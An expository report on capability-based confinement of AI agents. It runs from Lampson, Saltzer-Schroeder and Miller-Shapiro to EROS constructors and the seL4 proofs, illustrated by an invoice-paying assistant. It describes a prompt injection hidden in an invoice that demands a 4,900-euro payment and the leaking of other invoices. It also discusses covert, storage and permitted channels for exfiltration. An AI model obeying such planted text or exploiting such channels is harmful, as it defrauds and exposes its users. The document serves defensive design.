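# Capability-based confinement of AI agents: least authority, kernel-attested sender identity, and what they do and do not prevent

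## Authority, AI agents and the confinement problem

Capability-based confinement is a way of running a program so that it can reach only the files, services and other programs to which it holds an unforgeable reference. Operating-system designers call such a reference a capability: it names an object and at the same time permits certain operations on it. The idea dates from the 1960s, when many users began to share one computer and nobody could vouch for everybody else's programs. It now bears on AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses actions on somebody's behalf, because the people who run an agent cannot fully predict what it will choose. (From here on "capability" always means the reference. What a model is able to do is its ability.)

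### How an agent acts

A language model only produces text. It affects the world through the harness, the ordinary software around the model. The harness gives the model a context containing the user's request, some standing instructions and a description of each available tool (read a file, search the web, send a message). When the model's output contains a tool call, meaning the name of a tool and its arguments in an agreed format, the harness runs the matching code and adds the result to the context. The model then produces its next output from the longer context. This loop repeats until the model writes a final answer instead of a call, or the harness stops it.

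The example used throughout is an assistant that reads invoices from one folder and asks a payment service to pay them. The user allows at most 500 euros per invoice and has approved three payees. One invoice includes a paragraph addressed to AI systems, in small print under the total. It says the supplier has changed banks and tells them to pay 4,900 euros to the account below and send copies of the other invoices for reconciliation.

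That paragraph is a prompt injection, which is text placed in material an agent reads in order to change what the agent does. It can work because the model receives the user's request and the invoice as one run of text. A harness can mark where the invoice begins and ends, and developers can train a model to ignore orders between the marks. But that behavior is a learned tendency, and nothing in the machine enforces it.

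The damage an obedient model can do depends on what the harness can reach. If the user starts the agent like any other program, it runs under the user's account, so the operating system lets it read whatever the user may read, including the mailbox and the tax records. Authority that a program can use merely by naming an object, because of who runs it, is called ambient authority. *Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro, 2003) illustrates the problem with the card game Solitaire. The game needs to draw in its window, receive the player's input and perhaps save to one file, but it runs with all of its user's authority and could search the user's email for something to sell. If it did, no component would have malfunctioned, and Miller and Shapiro locate the flaw in the whole approach to access control.

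They trace the flaw to the way programs use names, and illustrate this with two Unix commands that copy a file. The first, `cp foo.txt bar.txt`, gives `cp` two file names. Since the user might name any file, `cp` must be able to open every file the user can open. In the second, `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the user's shell first opens both files, then passes `cat` two file descriptors, which are numbered handles to open files. On an ordinary system `cat` also runs with all the user's authority, but it could do this job with the two descriptors alone. An agent tool that takes a file name from the model and looks it up among all the user's files is in the same position as `cp`.

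### The access matrix and its two readings

Lampson (1971), in *Protection*, gave the standard way of writing down what each program may do. His access matrix has a row for each protection domain, the context in which a program runs (later writers mostly say "subject"), and a column for each object that needs protection. Each cell lists the operations that the subject may perform on the object. Part of the matrix for the invoice example might look like this:

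| | Invoice folder | Mailbox | Payment service | Bank account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | read | | request payment | |
| Mail program | write | read, write | | |
| Payment service | | | | transfer |

The mail program saves incoming invoices to the folder, which is how a stranger's text reaches the assistant.

Most cells of a real access matrix are empty, so storing the whole grid would waste space. A system can instead store each column with its object, as an access-control list. The invoice folder's list then records that the assistant may read the folder and the mail program may write to it. Or the system can store each row with its subject, as a list of capabilities. The assistant then holds one capability for the folder and one for the payment service. According to *Early Capability Architectures*, Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn of MIT introduced the word "capability" in 1966,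 in their plan for a hypothetical operating-system supervisor.

On paper the two readings hold the same information. They differ in what a program has to present when it wants something. Under access-control lists it presents a name, and the system looks up who is asking. On an ordinary desktop the answer is the user's account, so the row that counts is the user's own, which is very long. An administrator can shorten it by giving the agent a separate account, and this helps, though the agent can still use any right in that shorter row, on any task, by naming the object. Under capabilities the program presents the list entry itself. A reference in this sense, as Miller and Shapiro define it, combines indivisibly the designation of an object, the permission to access it and the means of doing so. A program that has no reference to the mailbox has no way even to phrase the request. (How programs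 come to hold references, and pass them on, is the next section's subject.)

Capabilities make it harder to find out who can read the mailbox. An administrator using access-control lists can check one list, but in a capability system someone must search every subject's capabilities or have kept records from the start.

### Permission and authority

The assistant's row has no entry under "bank account", yet its purpose is to get money out of that account. Miller and Shapiro separate permission from authority, which everyday talk of "access" does not distinguish. A permission is an operation that a program may carry out directly on an object. Authority is every effect the program can bring about, directly or through other programs that act on its requests. In their example, Alice may read a system file and Bob may not, but Alice sends Bob copies of the text. Bob has no permission to read the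 file, but the arrangement of permissions and Alice's behaviour together give him authority to read it.

There are two ways to work out what the assistant can do to the bank account. The first uses only the matrix. The assistant can reach the payment service, and the service can transfer anything, so the safe assumption is that the assistant can send the entire balance anywhere. The second also considers what the service's code does. If the code refuses any payment above 500 euros and any payee outside an approved three, the assistant can only cause payments of up to 500 euros to those three parties. Miller and Shapiro call the first an arrangement-only bound and the second a partially behavioural one. They complain that formal security research had for thirty years used only the arrangement of permissions. It therefore treated all programs as hostile and "proved" that capability systems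 could not enforce certain policies that programmers were already enforcing with small trusted programs.

The tighter bound holds only if the payment service's code is correct. It also does not yet limit the number of payments, so unless the service matches each one to an invoice, the assistant can still empty the account, though only by paying approved payees 500 euros at a time.

The same distinction applies to prompt injection. Whoever wrote the paragraph on the invoice has no permission on anything in the matrix. If the model follows the injected instructions, the writer gains authority through the assistant, as Bob did through Alice, and can gain as much as the assistant has. With an agent that has ambient authority, that includes the mailbox and the tax records, whereas the assistant in the matrix can only read invoices and request payments that the service may refuse.

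In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder set out the relevant design rule in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*: every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". They wanted this mainly because it limits the damage from an accident or error and leaves fewer programs to audit when somebody suspects misuse. Miller and Shapiro find it unclear whether "privileges" here means permissions or authority, and they consider the difference enormous. As in the invoice example, an assistant whose only permission is to call a payment service that carries out every request has authority over the whole account. Least authority, the rule that a program gets only the authority its present task needs, covers this case, which a count of permissions would miss. How much authority a task needs also depends on how it is set up. Miller and Shapiro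 point out that as long as `cp` takes names, its *least* authority is everything the user can do to the file system.

### What has to work for a limit to hold

A matrix is only a description, so some part of the system has to enforce it. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), an expert panel's report for the US Air Force, called that part a reference monitor. It checks every reference a program makes to another program, data or a device against a list of authorised references. The panel required an implementation to be tamper-proof, invoked on every reference, and small enough to analyse and test completely.

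The panel measured the Honeywell 635, a commercial machine of the day running the GCOS III operating system, against these requirements. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own memory, but user programs relied on the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with that check suspended. If GCOS III itself was considered the monitor, it was too large, since with its supporting software it came to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions. As evidence that it could be tampered with, the panel pointed to the number of teams that had already broken in.

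In present systems the kernel does most of the monitor's work. It is the part of the operating system that has full control of the hardware, and other programs must go through it to reach files, devices and each other. The trusted computing base is all the parts that must work correctly for the protection to hold, and it usually includes more than the kernel. In the invoice example it includes the hardware, the kernel and the payment service, whose code is the only place the 500-euro limit exists. It also includes the harness if the harness decides which tool calls go through. The model should not be part of it, because a limit that depends on the model obeying it is only an instruction, and the model might follow the instruction in the planted paragraph instead.

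Saltzer and Schroeder add two principles that matter for agents. The first is that access should be denied by default, so that a forgotten rule causes a refusal, which somebody soon notices, rather than an unnoticed grant of access. The second is that the system must check every access to every object, which they note requires a foolproof way to identify the source of each request.

### Lampson's problem

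Even if all of this works and a program can access only what its user has granted, it can still fail that user. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who gives data to a service that someone else wrote. It may do its job badly, or it may pass the data to the service's owner. Lampson saw no general technical cure for bad work short of certifying the program, but the customer at least has the wrong results as evidence. A leak generally leaves no sign, but Lampson thought technical safeguards against leaks were possible. He defined the confinement problem as the task of running a program so that it cannot transmit information to any other program except its caller.

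He wanted this for an *arbitrary* program. Some programs will stop working under confinement, and Lampson accepted that. None of them may leak.

His examples of leaks use three kinds of channel. Storage channels run through anything the system keeps that the confined program can write and an outsider can read. A temporary file will do. So will a file lock: one program opens a file, a second finds it unavailable, and one bit has crossed between them without either writing a word. Legitimate channels are those the service needs for its work, and Lampson's example is the bill. Its owner must receive a copy, and even a tightly restricted form can carry a few bits or tens of bits of the customer's data. Covert channels were never meant to carry information at all. A service can alternate between heavy computing and heavy disk use while another program watches the machine speed up and slow down.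 (How much data such channels carry comes up later, with the methods of confinement.)

The invoice assistant has all three kinds of channel. A shared temporary folder is a storage channel if the assistant can write to it, and the timing of its payment requests is a covert channel. The payment request itself is a legitimate channel, which this report calls a permitted channel, and it can carry the most information of the three if it includes a free-text reference line. An approved supplier could plant text that asks the assistant to put a competitor's prices in that line. The payment would have the correct amount and an approved payee, but it would also send the prices to the supplier.

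Lampson proposed rules for closing the channels. Total isolation, under which a confined program calls no other program, is sufficient but impractical for an assistant that has to make payments. A more practical rule requires any program it calls to be either trusted or itself confined. For legitimate and covert channels he added masking, which means that the caller determines everything the confined program puts into them. Masking is plausible for a bill because a customer can compute the charge from published prices. It is harder to apply to an agent. The user can fix the payees, cap the amount and remove the reference line, but determining every amount in advance would mean doing the invoices by hand. The model therefore has to be left some choices, and any choice that an outsider can observe is a channel.

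Lampson was concerned with programs leaking information. An agent can also move money or delete files, so confinement has to cover its effects too. A confined program can affect the outside or send information to it only through channels its user has approved.

### Three causes of harm

Suppose the assistant pays 490 euros to an approved supplier who was owed 49. The bank statement would look the same whether planted text in the invoice asked for the larger sum, the model misread a decimal point with no adversary involved, or the model overpaid to further a goal that neither its developers nor its user wanted.

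Most other remedies depend on the cause. A filter that looks for suspicious instructions in invoices can't help with a misread decimal. Testing on sample invoices will reveal common misreadings, but it may miss a model that behaves well whenever it is being tested. Confinement works without knowing the cause, because it limits what comes out of the harness whatever happened in the model. This was true of the theory before anyone applied it to language models. Lampson gave "malice or error" as the original reason for protection mechanisms, and in a later note he asked for a method that holds for any program.

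The three causes share a bound only if the mechanism can withstand the worst of them. Misreading a decimal doesn't make an agent look for a flaw in the kernel, but planted text or a model with its own purposes might steer it towards one. Anderson found that the commercial designers of 1972 had assumed a benign environment and built their controls to contain accidents, and that those controls failed under deliberate attack. The 490-euro payment doesn't depend on a kernel flaw. The payment service, working as intended, allows it because it is under the limit and goes to an approved payee.

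## How object capabilities limit what an agent can reach

In a capability system, what a program can do depends on the references it holds, so any limit on an agent depends on the rules for how references spread. The object-capability model is the standard set of such rules. It treats everything in the system as an object, including running programs, folders and payment services. An object consists of code and the references it holds. It can affect other objects only by sending messages along those references, and a message can carry data, references or both.

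### How a program comes to hold a reference

Some references exist when the system starts because whoever set it up put them there. These are the initial conditions, and they include the payment service's reference to the bank account. Suppose a small program, the launcher, then starts the invoice assistant on the user's behalf. By parenthood, an object that creates another receives the only reference to it, so at first only the launcher can send the assistant a message. By endowment, the creator can give the new object any reference it holds. The launcher gives the assistant references to the invoice folder and the payment service but withholds its reference to the mailbox. The last way to get a reference is introduction, in which an object that holds references to two others can send one of them a message containing a reference to the other.

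A program can't get a reference any other way, such as by looking up a name or guessing a memory address. Miller and Shapiro therefore don't count C++ or Java as object-capability languages. A C++ program can turn a number into a pointer, and Java's mutable static variables let two objects interact when neither holds a reference to the other.

Some systems represent a capability as a long secret number. Miller, Yee and Shapiro, in *Capability Myths Demolished*, call these password capability systems and give Amoeba, a distributed operating system, as an example. Unless the designers take extra precautions, anyone who learns the number has the capability, so it can be sent anywhere data can. An access token pasted into a model's context has the same weakness, since the model can copy it into an email. A harness avoids this by keeping the references out of the model's context. The model writes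 only a tool name such as `pay`, and the harness looks it up in the assistant's table of references. Planted text may get the model to write `read_mailbox`, but the harness does nothing if the table has no entry by that name.

### Why unconnected programs stay unconnected

The references in an object-capability system can be drawn as a graph, with a dot for each object and an arrow from each reference's holder to the object it designates. If the dots form two groups with no arrow between them in either direction, no sequence of steps can add one, whatever the programs in either group try. Miller and Shapiro summarize this as "only connectivity begets connectivity". When an object creates another, the new dot joins the creator's group. If the creator endows the new object with references, those arrows lead to objects the creator already pointed to, which are also in that group. Introduction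 adds an arrow between two objects that the introducer already pointed to, so all three were already in one group. Initial conditions apply only at the start, so they can't add an arrow later.

The argument must ignore the direction of the arrows. If the launcher points to both the assistant and the mailbox, no route along the arrows leads from the assistant to the mailbox, but the launcher could pass the assistant its reference to the mailbox at any time. So the launcher must either belong to the trusted computing base or give up one of the two references once the assistant is running. The argument also covers only messages, since a covert channel can exist without an arrow.

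### What the invoice assistant can affect

With the launcher trusted and left out, the invoice system has five arrows:

```
assistant        ->  invoice folder   (read)
assistant        ->  payment service  (request payment)
payment service  ->  bank account     (transfer)
mail program     ->  invoice folder   (write)
mail program     ->  mailbox          (read, write)
```

All six objects are connected, so the argument about separate groups rules nothing out here. A more precise calculation follows the direction in which effects travel. It starts by marking the assistant. Each pass then marks every object that a marked program can write to or send a request to, and every program that reads a marked object. The calculation ends when a pass marks nothing new.

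The first pass marks the payment service but not the folder, because the assistant can only read the folder. The second pass marks the bank account, and the third finds nothing new. The assistant can therefore affect the payment service and the account, but not the mailbox or the mail program. Running the procedure backwards finds everything that can affect the assistant. Apart from the payment service's replies, that is the folder, the mail program that writes to it, the mailbox that program reads, and anyone who can email the user. The planted paragraph reached the assistant by this route.

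This calculation held the arrows fixed, but they can change in a running system. A payment request has to include a reference for the reply, and the payment service could use it to send the assistant a reference to the bank account itself. The mail program could leave a reference to the mailbox in the folder, if the folder can store references as well as data. A well-known objection to capabilities, discussed in the next section, rests on that possibility. A bound based only on the arrangement of references therefore gives what Miller and Shapiro call a reliable "no" or a "maybe". Access to the mailbox is a "no" as long as the folder stores only data, while arbitrary transfers remain a "maybe" until somebody reads the payment service's code.

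### One shared file

Suppose the user also runs a web-browsing helper, and somebody adds a notes file in which the assistant can list companies for the helper to look up:

```
assistant   ->  notes file  (write)
web helper  ->  notes file  (read)
web helper  ->  network     (send, receive)
```

Now the first pass marks the payment service and the notes file. The second marks the bank account and the helper, because the helper reads the notes, and the third marks the network. The assistant has gained only one entry in the access matrix, for writing to the notes. Its "network" cell is still empty, but what it writes can now leave the machine.

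How much information the assistant can send out depends on the helper. If the helper types every line of the file into a search engine, the assistant can write a competitor's prices where a company name should be. If the helper is a short program that accepts only an eight-digit registration number and queries one official register, the assistant can choose only which numbers to send. If the helper is another language model, nobody can tell from its code how it will treat the notes, so the only safe assumption is that it may follow any instructions they contain.

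Bishop's *The Sharing of Rights and Information in a Capability-Based Protection System* has separate rules for rights and for information, and two of the information rules apply to the notes file. Under the "post" rule, a program that reads a file can learn things from another program that writes to it, so the helper can learn from the assistant through the notes file. Under the "spy" rule, a program that can learn from a second program can also learn what that second program reads. The assistant reads the invoices, so the helper can learn what is in them. Bishop draws these connections as dashed arrows because they confer no right that could be passed on. The helper can learn the invoices' contents even though it never gets permission to read the invoice folder and no exchange of references in this system could give it that permission.

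So far the file only carries information from the assistant to the helper, so it is fairly useless because the assistant never sees the answers. Once the helper can also write to the file and the assistant can read it, every web page the helper visits can affect the assistant and, through it, the bank account.

### Handing out less

Often the holder of a capability wants to pass on fewer operations than it permits. No special mechanism is necessary. The holder creates an intermediate object that keeps the original reference to itself and forwards only some messages, then hands out a reference to the intermediate object. This is attenuation. A read-only view of the invoice folder looks like this:

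```
function readOnlyView(folder):
    return new object with
        list():      return folder.list()
        read(name):  return the text of folder.read(name)
```

The new object has no `write` operation for the assistant to call. For the view to be read-only, `read` must also return only the invoice's text. If it returned a writable file object, the assistant could change the invoice through that object.

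An intermediate object can also remember things, which a plain list of permitted operations cannot do. So it can enforce a total budget as well as a limit per payment:

```
function spendingLimit(service, payees, perPayment, budget):
    return new object with
        pay(payee, amount):
            if payee not in payees: refuse
            if amount <= 0 or amount > perPayment: refuse
            if amount > budget: refuse
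            budget = budget - amount
            return service.pay(payee, amount)
```

With a limit of 500 euros per payment and a budget of 2,000, the assistant can spend at most 2,000 euros of the user's money, all of it with approved suppliers. This holds even if the service behind the wrapper would carry out any request, provided the assistant can reach the service only through the wrapper. The check for zero and negative amounts is easy to forget, and without it a payment of minus 10,000 would raise the budget. The object also has to handle one request at a time, or two payments could both pass the budget check before either was deducted.

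If the assistant starts a sub-agent to deal with one supplier, it can use the same function to wrap its own payment capability again, limit it to one payee and a budget of 100 euros, and pass the new wrapper to the sub-agent. It doesn't need an administrator to do this, and no wrapper it makes can permit more than the capability it already holds.

### Switching a reference off

Chander, Dean and Mitchell wrote in 2001 that where capabilities are unforgeable references, revocation is infeasible. The worry has a real basis, because once a program holds a reference, nobody else can reach in and remove it. Miller and colleagues call the conclusion the Irrevocability Myth and answer it with a forwarder, which Redell had described as early as 1974:

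```
function revocable(target):
    forwarder = new object with
        on any message m:
            if target is none: refuse
            pass m to target and return the answer
    switch = new object with
        off():  target = none
    return forwarder, switch
```

The launcher gives the assistant the forwarder and keeps the switch. While the switch is on, the assistant can use the forwarder as if it were the payment service. When the launcher calls `off`, the forwarder loses its target and stops working. This also cuts off everyone the assistant passed the forwarder to, since they never had direct access to the payment service.

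Miller and colleagues concede that the switch revokes no capability. The assistant keeps its reference to the forwarder and loses only the access it had through it, so an analysis that counts only permissions will show no change. Miller and colleagues think the confusion comes from a popular comparison of capabilities with physical keys, which people can copy and give to anyone. If capabilities were only keys, the myth would be true, because a key cannot stand for another object that decides whether to keep opening the door.

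The forwarder still has limits. Whoever hands out the reference must plan for revocation beforehand, because a direct reference can't be taken back. Miller and Shapiro add that the target must not give out a direct reference to itself. If the payment service ever does so in answering a request, the assistant can keep that reference and bypass the forwarder. Revoking access also can't make an agent forget invoices it has already read.

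Forwarders also complicate auditing. The system's list of programs with access to the payment service will include the forwarder but omit the assistant behind it. Miller and Shapiro point out that this requires no misbehavior, since a careful user who limits every grant will produce such a list. A long chain of forwarders could also slow each request, but according to Miller and colleagues, the capability operating systems KeyKOS and EROS cache the result so that most requests go through quickly.

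### What can be decided in advance

The marking procedure above always finishes because its graph is finite and fixed. Prediction is harder when programs keep creating objects and passing on rights. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) studies this problem for access matrices in general. A system in its model has finite lists of rights and commands. Each command checks for certain rights in certain cells, then carries out a fixed series of primitive operations. Each operation enters or deletes a right, or creates or destroys a subject or object. For example, a command might let a file's owner enter "read" in a friend's cell. The safety question is whether any sequence of commands, starting from a given matrix, can put a particular right into a cell that lacked it. The analyst first removes trusted subjects, because an owner can always give a right away, which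 would make the answer uninformative.

No algorithm answers this question for every system. To prove it, Harrison and his co-authors used an access matrix to simulate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. A subject represents each cell of the machine's tape, and each subject "owns" the next, which records their order. Each subject has a right over itself that represents the symbol in its cell. The subject for the cell being read has a second right over itself, which represents the machine's current state. Commands simulate the machine's moves by deleting the rights for the old symbol and state and entering the new ones. When the machine runs off the end of its tape, a command creates another subject. The right that represents the final state appears in the matrix exactly when the machine reaches that state. Since no algorithm can tell for every Turing machine whether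 that will happen, none can decide safety for every access matrix.

Harrison and colleagues noted that this result rules out a single method for all systems but leaves room for methods that suit particular ones. Miller and Shapiro likewise object to the common reading that nobody can ever calculate whether a right will leak. They argue that the result only shows how easy it is to *design* rules with that defect. Harrison and colleagues gave a method for systems in which every command performs a single primitive operation, though they admitted these are unrealistic, since even creating a file and recording its owner takes two. They also classed the problem for such systems as NP-complete, which means that any general method probably needs time exponential in the size of the problem. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later found an error in part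 of the argument for that classification, which wrongly treated these systems as monotonic (roughly, as if removals could never matter). If no command can create anything, safety is decidable but still very hard to compute in general.

Researchers developed the take-grant model in response. It fixes the rules instead of letting a designer invent them. Arrows carry rights, including "take" and "grant". A program with the "take" right over an object can copy to itself any right the object holds, and a program with the "grant" right can copy its own rights to the object. Programs can also create objects and give up rights. Lipton and Snyder (1977), in *A linear time algorithm for deciding subject security*, showed that under these rules an algorithm can answer the safety question in time proportional to the number of dots plus arrows in the graph. When every dot is an active program, a program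 can obtain a right exactly when another program already holds it and a chain of take or grant arrows connects the two.

A right can pass along the chain whichever way the arrows point. *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model* (Snyder, 1980) gives an example in which program A can grant rights to program C, and C holds a right over B that A lacks. A creates an object D, over which it has both take and grant rights, and gives C the right to grant to D. C then grants D its right over B, and A takes that right from D. The right has moved from C to A, even though the original arrow points from A to C.

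C had to cooperate, and the basic test assumes that every program does. Snyder also analysed theft, in which a program obtains a right without any original holder granting it to anyone. He proved that theft is possible only if the thief can acquire the take right over one of those holders. The payment service can receive references from the invoice assistant, which resembles a grant arrow, but nobody has a take arrow to the service. The assistant can obtain the bank account capability only if the service gives it away, so the service's code is what needs checking. Bishop found that the corresponding test for information, which covers the notes file, also takes only linear time.

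### Whether the two readings of the matrix are equivalent

Many people have concluded from the access matrix that access-control lists and capabilities are equivalent, a belief Miller and colleagues call the Equivalence Myth. To show that it was common, they persuaded the security researcher David Wagner to say on record that he had believed it.

They reply that an access matrix records only who holds which right at one moment. The four rules cover how the entries may change, and two systems with the same matrix can differ widely in the changes they allow. Lampson proposed rules for changing the matrix, but teachers mostly taught it without them.

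An access-control list is stored with the folder and has to name the subjects that may use it, so the system needs an up-to-date register of subjects. Because programs start and stop all the time, such systems in practice register user accounts instead. A capability list belongs to the running program and needs no register. If ten copies of the assistant each handle a different supplier, each can hold capabilities for its own folder and budget. With access-control lists, all ten would normally run under one account and could read one another's invoices. An owner usually controls changes to the whole access-control list for a resource, whereas in a capability system each program manages the references it holds.

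Access-control lists and capabilities are not equivalent, but they differ less than calling their equivalence a "myth" suggests. Miller and colleagues identify only one difference that access-control lists cannot remove: a program using them names a resource with something that carries no permission. This has consequences for programs that act on others' requests, as discussed later. Miller and colleagues describe the other differences as true of the systems they know, and acknowledge that Lampson's matrix could have a row for every process. An operator who creates a new account for every run of an agent gets much of the same separation between runs, but has to administer all those accounts.

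### Existing software and the first grants

A more practical objection is that most software expects ambient authority. The `cp` command, for instance, won't work if someone gives it two open files instead of their names. This matters for agents because much of their usefulness comes from running ordinary tools. A compiler or a spreadsheet library opens its settings, temporary files and sometimes network connections by name, so it will probably fail without ambient authority. A developer can either rewrite the tool to accept references or give it a private set of names that lead only to what the task needs. With the second approach, `cp` can still use every name available to it, but those names can be limited to the two files involved in the copy.

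Miller and colleagues consider Unix file descriptors nearly equivalent to object capabilities, since a program can use one even if it has no right to look up the file. But programs pass descriptors to each other through sockets, and an access-control list controls who may connect to a socket, so an administrator who wants to know where a descriptor might end up still has to study the file permissions.

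Even in a pure capability system, someone must choose the initial conditions and the endowments. Miller and Shapiro leave this to the system's owner, who can set the rules when the system first starts and when new users join. She can't later change the rules to take rights away from programs that already hold them, but she can build a closed environment and admit only programs that start with the rights she gives them. For the invoice assistant, someone has to decide that it may read the folder but not write to it, which three suppliers it may pay, and that 2,000 euros is enough. If the grants are too narrow, the assistant stops halfway through the job, and a user in a hurry may then give it the whole home directory, which the system will allow it to use.

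The user also cannot judge each grant by itself. Even write access to a notes file can be risky if the helper reads the file and can use the network. The helper may also belong to somebody else, who can give it new references without telling anyone.

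## How a program is confined, and what has been proved

A user who didn't write a program can't see which references came with it. The invoice assistant might come with a connection to its vendor's server. It could then send the invoices there, however carefully the user chose the folder and the spending limit. KeyKOS and its successor EROS dealt with this by putting a trusted program, called a factory in KeyKOS and a constructor in EROS, between the vendor and the user.

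### Factories and constructors

Miller and Shapiro describe a simplified factory. Max has written a calculator program, and Cassie wants to use it on her accounts without Max learning the figures. Max gives his code to a factory maker that Cassie trusts and gets back a factory that contains the code and no references. Cassie checks that the factory is genuine by looking for a mark that only this maker can apply. She then asks it for a new calculator and supplies all the calculator's references herself. This keeps Max from seeing her accounts without her having to read his code. If she makes ten calculators, they can't communicate with one another unless she connects them.

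Most software also needs data files and helper programs, so an EROS constructor accepts capabilities from the builder as well as code, and it tests each one. Shapiro (2005), in *Re: instance and instantiator*, a message to a developers' mailing list, sets out the test. A capability is safe in any of these cases:

1. It is one of a small number of kernel-implemented capabilities that the designers class as safe by definition.
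2. It is read-only and also "weak".
3. It leads to another constructor, already sealed against changes, which certifies that its own product passes this test.

Any other capability makes the product unconfined.

The "weak" restriction stops a program from using a read-only capability to obtain one that permits writing. Suppose a program holds a read-only capability to a node, a kernel object that stores other capabilities, and one of those permits writing. Without this restriction, the program could fetch that capability and use it to write to the outside. When a program fetches a capability through a weak one, the kernel first reduces it to a weak, read-only capability. If the fetched capability is to an endpoint, the kernel object through which programs send messages to a service, the kernel turns it into one that does nothing. Everything the program can reach from a weak, read-only capability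 is therefore read-only too, however many steps away it is. In another message that month, Shapiro (2005) adds that the system can guarantee this only for objects that the kernel itself implements, not for a service that promises to treat a request as read-only.

The third rule lets a builder assemble a large confined system from smaller ones. The constructor does all this testing while the builder installs the capabilities, and stores the result. A user who later asks whether the program is confined gets that yes or no before handing over any data.

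### The test on the invoice assistant

Suppose the vendor puts these items into the assistant's constructor:

| Item | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Program code | safe | read-only and weak |
| Table of tax rates | safe | read-only and weak |
| Constructor for a PDF reader | safe | sealed, and its product is confined |
| Endpoint of the vendor's error-report service | unconfined | no rule covers it |

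The last item alone makes the answer "no". The vendor may only want to know about crashes, but the assistant could put the text of an invoice into a crash report. If the vendor builds a second version without that endpoint, its constructor will return "yes". The launcher can then create an instance and give it the read-only folder, the payment capability with its spending limit, and some memory.

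The constructor doesn't test what the launcher hands over, because the user has approved it. A "yes" therefore means only that the vendor left the program no way to send data out. If the launcher also gives the assistant the notes file that the web helper reads, the invoices can still reach the network.

Some programs need protection from their users too. The payment service holds a capability to the bank account, and the assistant must never get that capability. Shapiro calls such programs suspicious subsystems. They check the capabilities their users supply, using other capabilities that the developer installed in the constructor. Almost every EROS program checks that its "space bank", the object that supplies its memory, is genuine. Without that check, a hostile user could supply memory that they can also read. The payment service's constructor would return "no", since it holds the bank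 capability. This means that users of the service have to trust its code, not that the service is defective.

### Boebert's objection

In 1984, Boebert argued that an unmodified capability machine, in which capabilities are the only control on a program's access to stored data, could not enforce the *-property (read "star property"). This rule is meant to keep secrets from reaching lower classification levels, and it lets a program write only to storage classified at or above its own level. A companion rule lets the program read only at or below that level.

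Miller and colleagues retrace his attack with two security levels, low and high, each with one program and one memory segment. The low program may read and write the low segment. The high program may read both segments but write only to the high one. The low program stores its capability to write to the low segment in that segment. The high program reads the segment and gets the capability. It can now copy secrets into the low segment for the low program to read, although neither program has exceeded its rights.

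The attack works only if a program can store a capability wherever it can store a number. In KeyKOS and EROS, reading or writing a capability is a different operation from reading or writing data, and each needs its own right. An administrator can therefore grant only data rights between levels, and then no capability can cross. Miller and Shapiro build the same barrier out of ordinary objects. In simplified form, it looks like this:

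```
function oneWayChannel():
    value = 0
    writer = new object with
        write(n):
            if n is not an integer: refuse
            value = n
    reader = new object with
        read():  return value
    return writer, reader
```

The low program gets the writer and the high program gets the reader. An analysis that considers only which objects are connected would still support Boebert, because the low program could send the writer a capability, and the writer might pass it on. The writer's code prevents this by accepting only integers.

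Later authors cited Boebert's paper as proof that capability systems can't confine programs, though he eventually called it "no more than an offhand remark". His argument remains correct for systems that can't distinguish capabilities from data, such as an agent with access tokens in its context.

### What the EROS proof covers

In *Verifying the EROS Confinement Mechanism* (2000), Shapiro and Weber set out to prove that no attack on confinement can succeed. The constructor's test establishes that a new program starts without any unapproved way to affect the outside, so they had to show that no later sequence of permitted operations could give it one. According to Miller and colleagues, the result applies to any capability system that controls the transfer of capabilities independently of the transfer of data, and it covers both confinement and the *-property.

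Shapiro and Weber proved this for a mathematical model. It holds for a running machine only if the kernel behaves like the model and the constructor performs its test correctly. *seL4 Enforces Integrity* (Sewell, Winwood and colleagues, 2011) points out that nobody had formally connected the EROS model to the code, so a programming mistake could break confinement on a real machine without affecting the proof. In *Re: confinement with endogenous verification* (2005), Shapiro conceded that EROS could contain bugs, but he thought it still had an advantage over POSIX, the standard behind Unix-like systems, because POSIX had no complete definition of correct behavior to compare the code with.

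### Two theorems about seL4

seL4 is a microkernel, a kernel that provides only basic services such as memory, threads and messages, and leaves the rest to ordinary programs. In 2009, its developers proved that its C code can do only what its abstract specification allows, which took about 25 person-years. Later teams could prove security properties of the much simpler specification and carry the results over to the code.

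Sewell and colleagues proved two theorems about changes to the system. To apply them, an analyst groups the system's programs and objects into components and writes a policy, a graph of the rights each component has over the others. The first theorem, integrity, is that a kernel call made by a component changes only what the policy allows that component to change. The second, authority confinement, is that the call leaves every component's rights within the policy. Neither theorem depends on what the component's code does, so both hold even if the code is hostile or too large to check. The researchers' example includes a router that runs on Linux, which has millions of lines of code.

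Both theorems apply only to policies that meet certain conditions. The component under study can't have full control over another. If one component can send capabilities to another, the analyst has to treat the two as a single component. Some programs fail these conditions because their job is to change other programs' rights. In the router example, a small manager disconnects the old router from one network and starts a new one on another. The theorems cover the periods before and after the manager runs, but somebody has to verify the manager's code separately. The launcher has the same role in the invoice system.

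Sewell and colleagues also found that a fast request-and-reply mechanism gave the client so much authority over the server that they had to treat the two as one component. In the 2011 proof, an assistant that requested payments this way would have counted as one component with the payment service, although a designer could use ordinary messages in both directions instead.

Integrity limits what the assistant can change, but it leaves open what the assistant can find out. Murray, Matichuk and colleagues (2013), in *seL4: from General Purpose to a Proof of Information Flow Enforcement*, addressed that question by dividing the machine into partitions and comparing two possible states of it. Slightly simplified, they proved this:

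```
For every partition p, every number of steps n,
and all reachable states s and t:

if    s and t agree on the scheduler's state
and   s and t agree on every partition whose information
      the policy lets reach p within n steps (including p)
then  p is the same after n steps from s
      as after n steps from t
```

For example, let *p* be the assistant's partition, and let *s* and *t* differ only in the mailbox. If the policy allows no flow of information from the mailbox to the assistant, directly or through other partitions, the assistant's partition will be the same in both cases, so the assistant can't infer anything about the mailbox from its own memory or the kernel's replies. In the actual invoice system, the mail program copies invoices from the mailbox to the folder. The policy would have to allow that flow, and the theorem wouldn't limit what the mail program copies.

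### What the information-flow theorem assumes

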